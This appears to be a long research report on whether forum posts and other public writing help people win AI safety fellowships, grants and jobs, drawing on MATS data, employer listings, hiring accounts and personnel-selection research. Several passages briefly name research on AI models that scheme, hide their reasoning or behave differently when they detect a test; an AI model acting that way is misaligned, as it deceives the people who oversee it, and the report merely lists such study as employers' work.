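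Nanda valued clear writing, good choice of problems, technical skill and scepticism about one's own results. His ideal application would teach him something new by setting out a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. Neither a polished essay without an investigation nor good experiments explained badly would meet that standard. Applicants could use language models for code and prose, but he would reject write-ups that read like careless AI output.

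He also accepted existing interpretability work, though he judged it by a higher standard. His stream is therefore the clearest case at MATS where a forum post might be the main evidence in an application, if it reports original experiments. Newcomers with no posts were at no obvious disadvantage, since five of his eight fellows in cohort 8.0 had started with minimal interpretability experience.

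Nanda and the central graders often disagreed. Of 23 people from his training programme who also entered the main selection process in summer 2026, 14 failed the second stage. Streams still ranked eight of those 14, so his trainees could be ranked without a high composite score, although many of those rankings may have come from Nanda's own stream. He may have been looking for different qualities, or his long test may have revealed ability that the graders could not see in a CV and short answers.

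Such a test takes applicants a lot of time, and a mentor has to read the results. Nanda tried to make the work useful to people he turned down, and some told him that applying had persuaded them to pursue research. Rejected applicants can also publish their write-ups afterwards, for example as forum posts.

### Other fellowships

A search found no public application form for any other AI safety fellowship, so there is no good evidence of whether they ask for posts or writing samples. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places the Anthropic Fellows programme beside MATS in the most competitive group, in a ranking it describes as "somewhat vibes based". Even if the two are similarly prestigious, they may select applicants differently. The applicant who joined the OpenAI safety team's stream in autumn 2026 had already applied unsuccessfully to the Astra fellowship and OpenAI's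 own safety fellowship.

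## What safety employers say and what hiring accounts show

Several AI safety employers welcome public writing, but they rarely require it and choose people mainly through tests and interviews. The clearest exception is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that in 2026 required a record of public work for some technical jobs. First-hand accounts suggest that a post helps its author get noticed more than it helps them get an offer.

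### What applicants send

UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job listing, which closed on 7 June 2026, was for a team that studies whether safety tests still work when AI models can recognise a test or hide their reasoning. It required every applicant to show good earlier work in the area, such as technical papers, blog posts or other public work. A good forum post could meet this requirement, but so could a paper or, presumably, open-source code. The requirement may have been less strict than it looks, because UK AISI encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they met the criteria.

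Anthropic gives the most direct advice on where to mention a post. In *Shape how AI meets the world*, it tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their résumé. About half of its technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined, so it does hire people without the obvious credentials, and a post could fill part of that gap. But Anthropic doesn't say how often a post leads to an interview, and it gives no feedback on résumés, so applicants can't find out whether anyone opened the link.

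METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, has valued blog posts when hiring senior researchers. Its *Research Stream Lead* listing describes several kinds of promising candidate, including people who have made major contributions to several influential research papers or blog posts. It also includes people whose public research, writing or code shows careful thinking and an ability to make progress on METR's own questions. But METR evaluates candidates "primarily through (paid) work tests".

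In March 2026, METR (2026) merged the applications for this job and its other research jobs into one opening. It was hiring mainly for a team that runs and improves its evaluations, and it asked for skills in research execution and software engineering. In a notice for similar work, METR listed strong writing only as a "nice to have", for people who would help write up evaluation results.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Applicants for its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* role had to send a CV and could add a cover letter and links to relevant work. Apollo uses AI tools to help screen résumés, but a person also looks at every one. In *We’re hiring*, the company says it wants a "proven record of authorship" and gives as examples code shipped, systems owned and programs built from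 scratch, rather than essays.

Redwood Research asks for a deep interest in AI safety, good communication and, for technical jobs, experience with machine learning and software engineering, but doesn't mention posts. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* says the organisation writes papers and blog posts on AI risk and shares them with companies and governments. Its staff can presumably judge applicants' posts, so the omission is only weak evidence that Redwood ignores them.

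OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't ask for posts in their general hiring descriptions either. OpenAI reviews the résumé and holds introductory calls about the applicant's work, motivation and goals. The only blog it mentions is its own, which it recommends that applicants read. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's safety team wants excellent people and has no single type in mind. In a notice for an alignment scientist, Google DeepMind required a doctorate in a technical field or equivalent practical experience, and listed knowledge of AI alignment as an advantage. A forum post could help show that knowledge but would hardly replace the doctorate or the experience.

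Five of these employers publish enough about their procedures to compare them.

| Employer | First submission | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Résumé and application questions | Live coding for technical jobs; conversational interviews for others |
| Apollo Research | CV, with optional cover letter and links to work | Call, take-home task, three technical interviews, final interview |
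| METR | CV, at least for general expressions of interest | Some combination of a code screen, take-home tests, interviews and a trial of about two days |
| OpenAI | Résumé | Introductory calls, then a skills-based assessment |
| UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* (technical jobs) | CV and short written statement | One or two skills assessments, two to four interviews |

None of the five has a stage for reading earlier work, so an applicant has to mention a post at the start and hope that a screener or interviewer finds it interesting enough to open.

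### Differences between jobs

Forum writing probably matters least in engineering. In March 2026, METR wanted an infrastructure engineer to have at least eight years of professional experience with cloud systems, and treated familiarity with AI safety as a bonus. Forum posts would not make up for missing years of experience. UK AISI required its engineers to have a public record, but they build research tools, and working code is more natural evidence of that skill than forum posts.

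Some employers don't strictly separate engineers from researchers. Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers even if they hope to do research. It says they will interview better and have as much influence on the company's direction as anyone else. A good programmer who has also written about alignment may therefore do better to apply as a programmer and mention the writing second.

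Empirical research jobs require writing, mostly about experiments. For an interpretability job, Anthropic wanted people who like writing up their results "even when they're null". METR expected a research lead to have reported earlier findings carefully and without exaggeration. UK AISI required its scientists to write concise research proposals and to find flaws in other people's safety claims. An honest post about a failed experiment could show most of these abilities, while even a highly upvoted post predicting when superintelligent AI will arrive would show few of them.

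Applicants whose strength is conceptual work have fewer jobs to apply for. Apollo Research listed conceptual insight into scheming as one of six strengths it sought, and didn't expect anyone to have all six. But the insight had to be practical, because Apollo wanted people who could turn vague ideas into concrete experiments. Redwood has advertised for a researcher in "conceptual reasoning capabilities", though that title may refer to how well AI systems reason about concepts.

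During an earlier hiring round at DeepMind, a researcher answering questions on LessWrong said they could imagine hiring someone with an only acceptable machine-learning interview and a rather bad coding interview, if the person's past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning. Many of the team's projects needed that skill. The researcher still wanted some knowledge of machine learning, because they didn't trust conceptual reasoning from people who barely understood how AI systems work in practice. This is about as favourable to conceptual forum authors as any employer's statement gets, but it implies that posts without some technical knowledge would not be enough.

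Policy research is the area where a candidate's earlier writing most resembles the job. Apollo Research expects a governance researcher to produce peer-reviewed papers, reports, technical memos and legal analyses. According to *Research Fellow*, from the policy research organisation GovAI, successful applicants have substantial research experience, and current fellows have published in leading journals and advised policymakers. People with less experience can use the same application to apply for a one-year Research Scholar post. Forum writing might help them more, since they have less other work to show.

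Public writing also carries more risk in policy. A speculative post that a safety researcher would enjoy debating could embarrass its author in front of a congressional office. A careers adviser at 80,000 Hours warned on the EA Forum that people who want to become political staffers or join think tanks should be careful how they present themselves online. The adviser said that in Washington it matters more to have a small group of people who can vouch for you. Publishing in policy outlets is one way to work towards that.

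The evidence on grantmaking and communications is much thinner, and a search found no current job postings for either. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, said that someone from quantitative finance or venture capital might have excellent skills for grantmaking but would still need to know more than the basic concepts of AI safety, perhaps including the strengths and weaknesses of competing strategies and who funds what. A detailed forum critique of several research agendas would be good evidence of such knowledge. Someone who recruits people into the field guessed that familiarity with the AI safety community matters less for communications than for strategy research. Articles for general readers would probably help a communications applicant more than technical posts on the Alignment Forum.

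### An applicant who became an employer

Marius Hobbhahn (2023), in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, described applying for jobs and later filling several positions. He applied to safety organisations in late summer 2022, while a doctoral student in machine learning. He later founded Apollo Research, where he had conducted about 70 to 100 interviews by the time he wrote in November 2023. His account is three years old, and both the field and its hiring tests have changed since.

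Hobbhahn had assumed a job would be easy to find because people kept saying the field needed researchers. He spent at most 10 to 20 hours on a plan that listed his strengths, his weaknesses and the organisations he might join, and asked friends to criticise it. He then applied only to the five or six organisations he preferred to independent research. He gave himself a 5% to 20% chance at each, and about a 50% chance of getting at least one offer. These estimates are consistent, since six independent applications with an 11% chance each would give a combined chance of 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%.

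He reached the final stages at several organisations but received no offer. He doesn't say what earned him the interviews. In the research interviews he talked about his earlier projects, and he also found it useful to explain his plans, because they were unrelated to his doctorate. An interviewer at a late stage asked detailed questions about the alignment problem that he couldn't answer. He knew right afterwards that he had failed, and the experience led him to change his research agenda.

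Several people and organisations that Hobbhahn had not contacted approached him to suggest that he apply for a job or to ask for help with a project, and they almost always named one of his blog posts as the reason. This is strong evidence that posts can help people discover a writer, but much weaker evidence that posts lead to jobs. Hobbhahn doesn't report that any of the approaches ended in an offer, and some may have come after his unsuccessful applications.

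As an employer, Hobbhahn mainly wanted to know whether a candidate had already done good work very close to the job. He imagined two applicants for an interpretability post with similar education and motivation. Both have good ideas for projects, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project, published the code and written a report. Three months is short compared with the five or so years of education each applicant has, but Hobbhahn thought it would make a huge difference. The code would show him the applicant's skill, finishing the project would show persistence, and still wanting the job afterwards would show interest.

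A forum author whose posts propose research directions is in much the same position as the first applicant, however original the proposals are, while one who posts the results of an experiment with a link to the code is in the position of the second. Hobbhahn's preference therefore supports the advice to publish, but only for posts of the second kind. He recommended MATS and similar programmes as an easier way to complete such a project than working alone.

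He also thought that hiring in AI safety was fairly meritocratic. After a rejection, he had often suspected a mistake until he learned who had got the job and immediately saw that they were a better fit. He was surprised by how much an interview revealed, and thought few people could pass for a good machine-learning engineer for an hour. He was well placed to judge, but his evidence is more about interviews than about the earlier screening of CVs. He was making comparisons with the people who were hired, and had less reason to think about those who never reached an interview.

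Hobbhahn had written that a rejection without an interview meant "You clearly aren't there yet", and Neel Nanda objected in the comments. Nanda, who had screened many CVs, called the process super noisy. He said that screeners easily give too much credit to qualifications and other visible achievements, and that some applicants bury the important facts in a badly written CV. Someone might also spend six months improving their skills and have nothing obvious to show for it. His MATS application included a ten-hour task at the time, and he learned far more from it than from a CV. He accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper and turned down others who looked good. Hobbhahn changed "clearly aren't" to "might not be".

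If Nanda's objection is right, screening could help or hurt forum authors. If screeners favour visible achievements, a good post on a CV may get its author past a stage where equally able people without posts fail. But screeners who overvalue degrees may skip the post and reject the author for lacking a doctorate.

### Later accounts and the missing cases

People writing since then have put more weight on personal contacts than Hobbhahn did. A recruiter of newcomers to the field guessed on the EA Forum that employers fill 30% to 50% of paid jobs without an ordinary open hiring round. They may ask their contacts for names, or offer a permanent job to someone who has already done volunteer or contract work for them. A commenter estimated that more than 80% of senior hires but only about 20% of junior hires are made without a public advertisement. Neither estimate comes from a survey. If they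 are even roughly right, a post that makes its author known to employers could be worth more than one that slightly improves an application.

The same recruiter described a skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and failed in the first round. The recruiter blamed a lack of "context", meaning familiarity with the field's organisations, concepts and culture. The recruiter listed forum activity among many ways to acquire and show context, and thought context mattered most for strategy research, theoretical research and management, and less for empirical research.

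A hiring manager at a small AI governance group disagreed with part of this. They didn't mind whether applicants knew the community's vocabulary, people or events, and had deliberately tried to hire outsiders. But they cared a great deal that applicants took AI's risks seriously and had thought about them. A few good posts would show this to both the recruiter and the manager, while a long history of forum conversations would impress the manager much less.

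A commenter on the EA Forum, who used to see hiring as a contest for a fixed number of jobs, argued that public evidence of ability can lead to a hire that would not otherwise happen. In the commenter's view, employers are pessimistic about applicants and struggle to recognise excellent ones. An employer may be willing to hire one person whose ability is well documented, but leave the job empty if the only other applicants are probably better but hard to assess. The argument is plausible for small organisations, which a bad hire can hurt badly, but nobody has measured how often it applies.

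Few people credit their posts with getting them a particular position. The clearest case is an EA Forum user who thought forum writing had helped them get research internships. They had discussed the employers' research in comments on the employers' posts and submitted their own posts as writing samples. Others in the same discussion reported less direct benefits. One had become visible enough that people contacted them, and another got careers and writing advice from someone who had commented on one of their posts.

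By contrast, Hobbhahn's 2022 applications failed, as did those of the software engineer whose Alignment Forum posts drew one dismissive sentence from MIRI. A search found no account by someone who stressed that a safety employer had hired them without any forum record. Many people may have been hired that way without saying so publicly, since those who never post are unlikely to start just to describe how they were hired. Unsuccessful forum writers also have reason to keep quiet, especially if they plan to apply again. The published cases therefore make forum writing look more useful than it is, by an unknown amount.

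### A post or a paper

Employers who mention both posts and papers rarely say they prefer one. UK AISI and METR list both as examples of good earlier work. The 80,000 Hours adviser thought many hiring managers would rather see a thoughtful blog post, even one that works through rough ideas, than rely on a CV alone, but added that a publication would be ideal. Nanda said a CV should make relevant publications prominent, along with work experience, degrees and projects.

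A paper helps more at the screening stage, because a recruiter who can't follow the research can still recognise a conference or journal. Specialists can read a post soon after the work is finished and see how the author answers criticism, which gives posts an advantage with them. It makes sense for someone with one completed experiment and a job application due next month to post the result with its code, then turn it into a paper later if it holds up. The journal publication record of GovAI's fellows suggests that a policy researcher has more reason to wait for the formal version.

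### From the form to an offer

Apollo's procedure shows where a post could still affect the outcome of an application. Suppose an applicant for a research job has published a post about an experiment on whether language models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The applicant links to the post on their CV and answers a short set of questions.

The post has its best chance of helping when applications are first screened. Hobbhahn thought that most technology companies working on AI safety received more than 100 applications for each job. According to Apollo Research, a candidate who goes through every stage has a 30-minute call, typically three one-hour interviews, and a one-hour interview with the leadership. Interviewing 100 people this way would take 450 hours, not counting the time to mark tests, so Apollo has to reject most applicants on paper. A clear line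 on the CV about what the experiment found might persuade a screener to keep an applicant, though the screener is less likely to read the whole post.

In the call, the interviewer asks about past work, achievements and motivation. The post gives the applicant something specific to talk about and makes their interest in AI scheming more believable. It can't help with practical matters, such as whether the applicant could work from London or San Francisco, where most of the staff are based.

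Apollo Research's take-home task lasts two to two and a half hours and closely resembles the job. Apollo doesn't set general coding puzzles, and it recommends that candidates prepare by building evaluations of language models. An applicant gets no credit on the task for having written a forum post, though running the experiment behind the post would have been good practice. A hiring manager outside Apollo wrote on the EA Forum that realistic tests like this reveal a lot, but more employers don't use them because they take a lot of work to prepare and each job often needs a new one.

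A test also gives the employer some control over who does the work. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks applicants to draft their own application answers before using Claude, the company's AI model, to refine them. They must complete take-home assessments without Claude unless Anthropic allows it. An employer can't set such rules for a forum post the applicant has already published.

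Interviewers can make up for this by asking about the post. They might ask why the author chose one model over another, which result was most surprising, or what the author would now do differently. Someone who did the work will usually answer much better than someone who only put their name to it. If the take-home task went slightly wrong, a convincing discussion of a real experiment could also reassure an undecided interviewer. The last interview, with leadership, covers motivation and fit with the organisation, and old posts can help or hurt there depending on what they reveal about the author.

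Apollo doesn't list a work trial, but METR's hiring process usually ends with one of about two days, which is paid where visa and other rules permit. A METR text from January 2023, still online, describes an ideal trial of one to four weeks. Even two days let future colleagues see how a candidate works, so a forum post can do little at that stage except settle a close choice between two people.

Neither organisation lists references among its published hiring stages, but an employer may still ask for them, and a referee the candidate met through a forum could then help. Rejected candidates can reapply to Apollo Research after six months and to Anthropic after twelve, or sooner if their skills or experience have materially changed. A popular new essay probably wouldn't count as such a change, but a finished project with a clear write-up might.

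## Whether public writing predicts good work

A post can help its author win a grant or a fellowship place even if it is a poor predictor of their later work. Testing whether posts predict good work would require scoring applicants' posts when they apply and comparing the scores with the quality of their later work. A search found no study that does this. The nearest evidence is MATS's comparison of other parts of its applications with fellows' later results, a review of early LTFF grantees, and decades of research on how employers in other fields choose people.

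### A test that predicted admission but not ratings

MATS mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the programme's mission. The average of the four ratings runs from roughly 1 to 10. Applicants to cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 all took the same CodeSignal coding test, so MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* could compare test scores with both admission and mentors' ratings. Correlations run from −1 (a perfect match in opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match in the same order).

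| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The test predicted admission fairly well, probably in part because reviewers could see the scores. But among the people admitted, those with higher scores did not earn higher ratings. Similarly, if selectors like forum posts, people who write them could get more places whether or not they do better research.

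### What the rest of the application predicted

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* predicted mentors' ratings from several application features combined. The features explained 8% of the variation in ratings among 57 fellows in cohort 7.0, 34% among 67 in cohort 8.0 and 26% among 55 in cohort 9.0. MATS summarizes the result as "less than 25%" for every cohort, but that is true only of cohort 7.0.

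Even these figures are probably too high, because MATS fitted and tested each model on the same fellows. The cohort 7.0 model apparently used five features, and the later two used nine. Nine features with no real connection to the ratings would explain about 17% of the variation among 55 people by chance (9 ÷ 54). The usual adjustment for this reduces 34% to about 23%, 26% to about 12%, and 8% to nothing.

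The four features added for the later cohorts were the central reviewers' scores, including one for publication record. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, these four scores alone explained 16% of the variation in cohort 8.0 and 18% in cohort 9.0. MATS also had a language model sort the skills on each résumé into three levels and counted the skills at each level. These counts explained only 5% and 6%. MATS warns that they are a crude version of its newer grading system, so this is not a fair test of that system. Still, the weak result is another reason to doubt that a count of forum posts would predict much.

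It is unclear how much the publication record score helped predict the ratings. In its overview, MATS calls the score the most consistent signal across cohorts. But its detailed analysis found no feature that was strong in all three cohorts, and its example of a feature that looked meaningful in the later two was research independence rather than publication record.

The score did better at predicting later publications, which is unsurprising because people who have published papers tend to publish more. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, it contributed more than any other feature to predicting which fellows in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 would publish. The full models had AUCs of 0.78 and 0.75, respectively. These results are also uncertain, since the 8.0 result covers only 21 fellows and the 9.0 result includes only 13 who had published about six months after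 their programme.

It is unclear whether forum posts count towards the publication record score. MATS lists blog posts separately from publications in its advice to applicants, but a reviewer may still have credited a good post. The outcome measure consists of papers and citations, so the result is evidence about published research, not about posts. A researcher whose best work appeared only on the Alignment Forum might have had a low score before MATS and no recorded publications afterwards.

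### How one impression can colour every rating

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of good work. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of someone raises every specific judgement about them. A mentor who enjoys working with a fellow may overrate their experiments, knowledge and commitment.

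The four qualities may also be correlated in reality, because someone who knows the field well is likely to design better experiments. One mentor's ratings cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but ratings from several people can help. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* analysed two large sets of job performance ratings by people in different positions, and found that the rater's position mattered much more, and the worker's general performance much less, than earlier research had suggested.

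The halo effect would be a particular problem for a study of forum writing. Suppose a mentor picks a fellow because he admires her posts, and his admiration later raises his ratings of her work. The posts would seem to predict her performance, even if the ratings only reflected his opinion of the posts. A fairer study would use assessors who did not know whose work they were reading.

Mentors may also rate fellows against what they have come to expect from MATS. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, even though the selection process changed. MATS infers from this that the quality of its applicants limits the quality of its fellows more than the selection process does. But the ratings would also have stayed flat if fellows had improved and mentors' expectations had risen with them.

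### What data on accepted people leave out

MATS has ratings only for the people it accepted, which can make a useful measure look useless. Suppose eight people apply to a funder, which ranks their writing from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). All eight would do research if they could, and the last row shows how good their research would be.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
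| Writing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Later research | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Across all eight applicants, the correlation between writing and research scores is 0.86. The funder accepts the four best writers, E to H, which raises the average research score from 4.5 among all applicants to 6.5 among grantees. Among those four, the correlation is only 0.20, so anyone who studied just the grantees would conclude that writing hardly predicts research quality.

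MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared the composite score from summer 2026 with a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI set for a stream they run together. Among the 87 applicants who finished the test, the correlation was 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). What psychologists call restricted range probably affected this result, since all 87 had already passed several cuts, and for most of them the composite had decided one of these.

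Selection can even make a useful measure look harmful. An applicant who gets in with a poor coding score probably has some other strength, such as deep knowledge of AI safety, while an excellent programmer may get in without that knowledge. Accepted fellows who code well would then tend to know less about AI safety. In cohort 8.0, coding test scores did correlate negatively (−0.33) with mentors' ratings of AI safety knowledge.

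MATS considers the coding result robust because it recurred in three cohorts, but all three contain only accepted people, so repeating the analysis does not remove the selection bias. The data are a good reason not to choose among strong applicants by small differences in coding scores, but much weaker evidence that the test would be useless across the whole applicant pool. The same would be true of forum writing if MATS found no link between fellows' earlier posts and their ratings.

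### What became of the LTFF's early grantees

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out how the people and projects funded in November 2018 and April 2019 had turned out. He briefly searched for each on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and compared what he found with what one might have expected from the grant. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

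| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations. Sempere found little information about another six, and if all six had also met expectations, the share would be 74%. At first he was inclined to treat a lack of information as failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess.

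This method favours people who post. Suppose half of 100 grantees post regularly, and 30 people in each half do good work. A reviewer searching online might find the good work of 27 people who post but only 15 who don't, and would then record success rates of 54% and 30% for two groups that did equally well. A survey can have a similar bias if the most engaged people are the most likely to answer, as MATS warns about its survey of 123 former fellows.

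Sempere kept most of his individual judgements private, to avoid distressing grantees or harming them with a mistaken verdict, so readers can't compare the grantees whose writing had impressed the fund with the rest. He published two examples. Robert Miles's videos on AI safety went from about 20,000 views each to 107,000, which Sempere counted as more successful than expected, though he was unsure how many researchers or donors they had produced. A LessWrong post had helped Vyacheslav Matyuhin get funding for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere judged the centre to be as successful as expected, but he relied heavily on Matyuhin's own account, as the LTFF had.

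He also observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, which fits Hobbhahn's preference for applicants who have finished a similar project.

### Evidence from other kinds of hiring

Personnel psychologists measure how well a selection method works by its correlation with later job performance, called its validity. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, summarise revised validity estimates for about two dozen methods and compare many of them with those in an influential 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. Their estimates allow for errors in measuring performance and, where they thought it appropriate, for restricted range.

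The last column below converts each validity *r* into the chance that, of two randomly drawn candidates, the one with the higher score does the job better. The formula, ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
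| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules. In this research, a work sample is a test in which candidates do part of the job, like the work tests that safety employers set. An existing piece of writing does not count as a work sample in this sense.

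Validity varies a lot around these averages. Sackett and colleagues expect structured interviews to have a validity between 0.18 and 0.66 in about 80% of settings. Work samples vary less, with an expected validity above 0.21 in 90% of settings. Employers can also do better by combining methods. Combinations drawn from five common methods had an average validity of 0.47.

Researchers disagree about how to correct these figures for restricted range. Earlier reviews estimated it from studies of job applicants and corrected every study by the same amount. Sackett and colleagues object that about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and that restricted range usually has little effect in such studies. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the resulting ranking "flawed and misleading", because differences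 between methods may partly reflect how restricted each set of studies was. So it is uncertain whether structured interviews predict performance better than work samples. Even the higher estimates from 1998 leave much of the variation in people's performance unexplained.

The revised table doesn't include reference checks. AIEH's *Reference Checking Evidence* gives the 1998 review's estimate for them as 0.26, which may be too high because Sackett and colleagues dispute that review's corrections. The recruitment writer John Sullivan cites a 2005 meta-analysis that put it at 0.29. OPM's *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, says that references predict performance better than years of experience do, and that asking every referee the same questions makes references more useful.

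In MATS cohort 9.0, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had a slightly higher average rating than the others (7.65 against 7.31). MATS found that knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve predictions based on the four reviewers' scores. Fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning had lower ratings than the others (7.18 against 7.67), though mentors were somewhat more likely to rank applicants with such referees in summer 2026.

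### How far a post resembles a work sample

Sackett and colleagues found that methods closely tied to a particular job, such as work samples, generally predict performance better than tests of general traits. A forum post is most like a work sample when the job consists of writing research reports or arguments.

Forum posts are only partly like work-sample tests, in which an employer gives every candidate the same task and time limit and marks the results by the same standard. A selector comparing two forum authors may be comparing an easy subject with a hard one, or a month's work with a weekend's, and both authors will have linked only to their best posts. A post therefore probably predicts performance less well than a good work sample, so 0.33 is an optimistic guess for posts.

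The discussion below a post is somewhat like an unstructured interview, since each author faces different questions and nobody scores the answers. Praise from an established researcher is more like a reference, though the researcher may know the author only from the post. A selector could get closer to a structured interview by asking every applicant the same questions about a piece of their own work.

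Work samples also suit people who already have the skills for the job. The value of a fellowship or grant for a newcomer depends partly on how fast that person will learn. Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, says in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that she was often unsure about candidates even after long work trials, because she cared most about their rate of growth, which she found even harder to assess than their current skill.

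The same post includes a senior researcher's attempt to check their own first impressions of 60 junior people. The researcher rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each person had seemed when they met and how promising they seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 points, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher guessed the earlier ratings years later, and based them on meetings rather than posts. A forum account keeps dated work, so a selector can compare an author's first posts with their latest to see how much they have improved, but nobody has tested whether that improvement predicts anything.

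## How authors respond when posts count

Even if good posts once came mostly from good researchers, that could change once authors learn that posts help with grants and jobs. Some might write to impress employers, keep quiet about organisations they hope will pay them, or have a language model write their posts.

### Posting for a career

An April Fools' post on the EA Forum gives mock advice on moving a personal brand there from LinkedIn. Its premise is that employers hire people they already know, so readers should make themselves known by publishing long posts full of frameworks, diagrams and displays of humility. The joke only works if readers recognise the habit, but it doesn't show how common the habit is.

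Advisers and fellowships openly encourage people to post for career reasons. MichaelA (2021) wrote in *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum* that "Maybe you should start posting?" was one of the most common things they said when giving career advice. SPAR, a programme that matches applicants with research mentors, suggests in *Advice for applying* that people interested in policy write a class paper on AI policy or start a blog, so that they have strong writing samples. In 2026, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* required a résumé and at least two references, and "highly recommended" links to written work such as blog posts.

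Authors rarely say that ambition shaped what they wrote. One LessWrong contributor admitted to starting on a topic mainly to get attention on the site, and said another had confessed to a similar motive. Both wanted attention rather than jobs, but the admission shows that the hope of being noticed can affect the choice of subject. A search found no survey that asks authors about career motives, and nobody seems to have checked whether applicants post more in the months before a deadline.

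Another LessWrong user once defended karma against a comparison with academic citations by pointing out that nobody on the site made a living from it. That defence is weaker if a post can help its author get a grant.

The best reply to the worry about authors' motives is that readers benefit from a useful post regardless. Someone who repeats an experiment to impress Apollo Research still tells everyone else whether the result holds up. Publishing also exposes the author to criticism, which an 80,000 Hours adviser recommends as a way to improve faster.

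This reply is convincing when selectors reward what helps readers. Authors have a reason to do an experiment well if a hiring manager will study it, but if the manager only glances at karma, they have a reason to pick popular subjects. That is why the MATS alumnus who wanted a karma-like measure asked for one that was harder to game. Empty posts also waste readers' time, since it can take a while to notice that a long, orderly post contains only two or three ideas.

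### Holding back criticism

Some people post criticism anonymously because they fear for their careers. In a discussion of *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a commenter from the research organisation Rethink Priorities was alarmed by how many people gave this reason. The commenter hoped these people were greatly exaggerating the risk that employers would reject someone over opinions posted on the EA Forum, and would find it very disturbing if they were not.

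Anonymity protects critics, but they get no credit for their criticism because selectors can't connect it to them. Anonymity also makes named accounts harder to interpret, because an author who has never criticised a funder may agree with the funder or may just be careful.

Researchers who wrote a paper criticising leading ideas in the study of existential risk gave a more detailed account. They said senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. They also said some people tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. The researchers didn't know whether the fear was justified, and one commenter thought some of the opposition they described sounded like ordinary reviewing. Their account is good evidence that colleagues were afraid, but not that any funder punished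 a critic.

Surveys add little evidence here. In the small survey behind *This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum*, one respondent blamed groupthink on the extra voting power that karma brings, and said they would otherwise write "often and happily". This complaint is about other users rather than employers. Another forum user set up a survey on how much pressure staff felt not to express their views in public. It asked for respondents' names, organisations and managers, all optional, and let readers see the answers, so the most worried people had good reason not to fill it in.

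RobertM (2023) thought most of the fear of speaking openly was misplaced, but based this on personal experience, not a survey. In *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, RobertM argued that a funder's best reason for turning down a critic would be that the criticism revealed a serious failure of reasoning. This could happen, but RobertM attributed most such fears among people acting in good faith to imposter syndrome. To set an example, RobertM used the post to oppose inviting organisations that advance AI hardware to career fairs at effective altruism conferences.

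Funders tolerate some disagreement. Coefficient Giving expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, and the LTFF gave Alex Turner $220,000 even though Habryka doubted his research direction. But disagreeing about research is safer than questioning a funder's competence or honesty. Someone with experience on the funding side praised Open Philanthropy as unusually open to criticism, but still thought that dependence on a single funder encourages grantees to keep quiet.

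A search found no documented case of someone losing out on an AI safety grant or job because of a critical post they wrote. Such cases would be hard to document, because grantmakers and employers seldom explain rejections. The PhD student who publicly complained about Alignment Forum membership still didn't become a member, but the administrators had already left his applications unanswered, so the post probably did him no harm.

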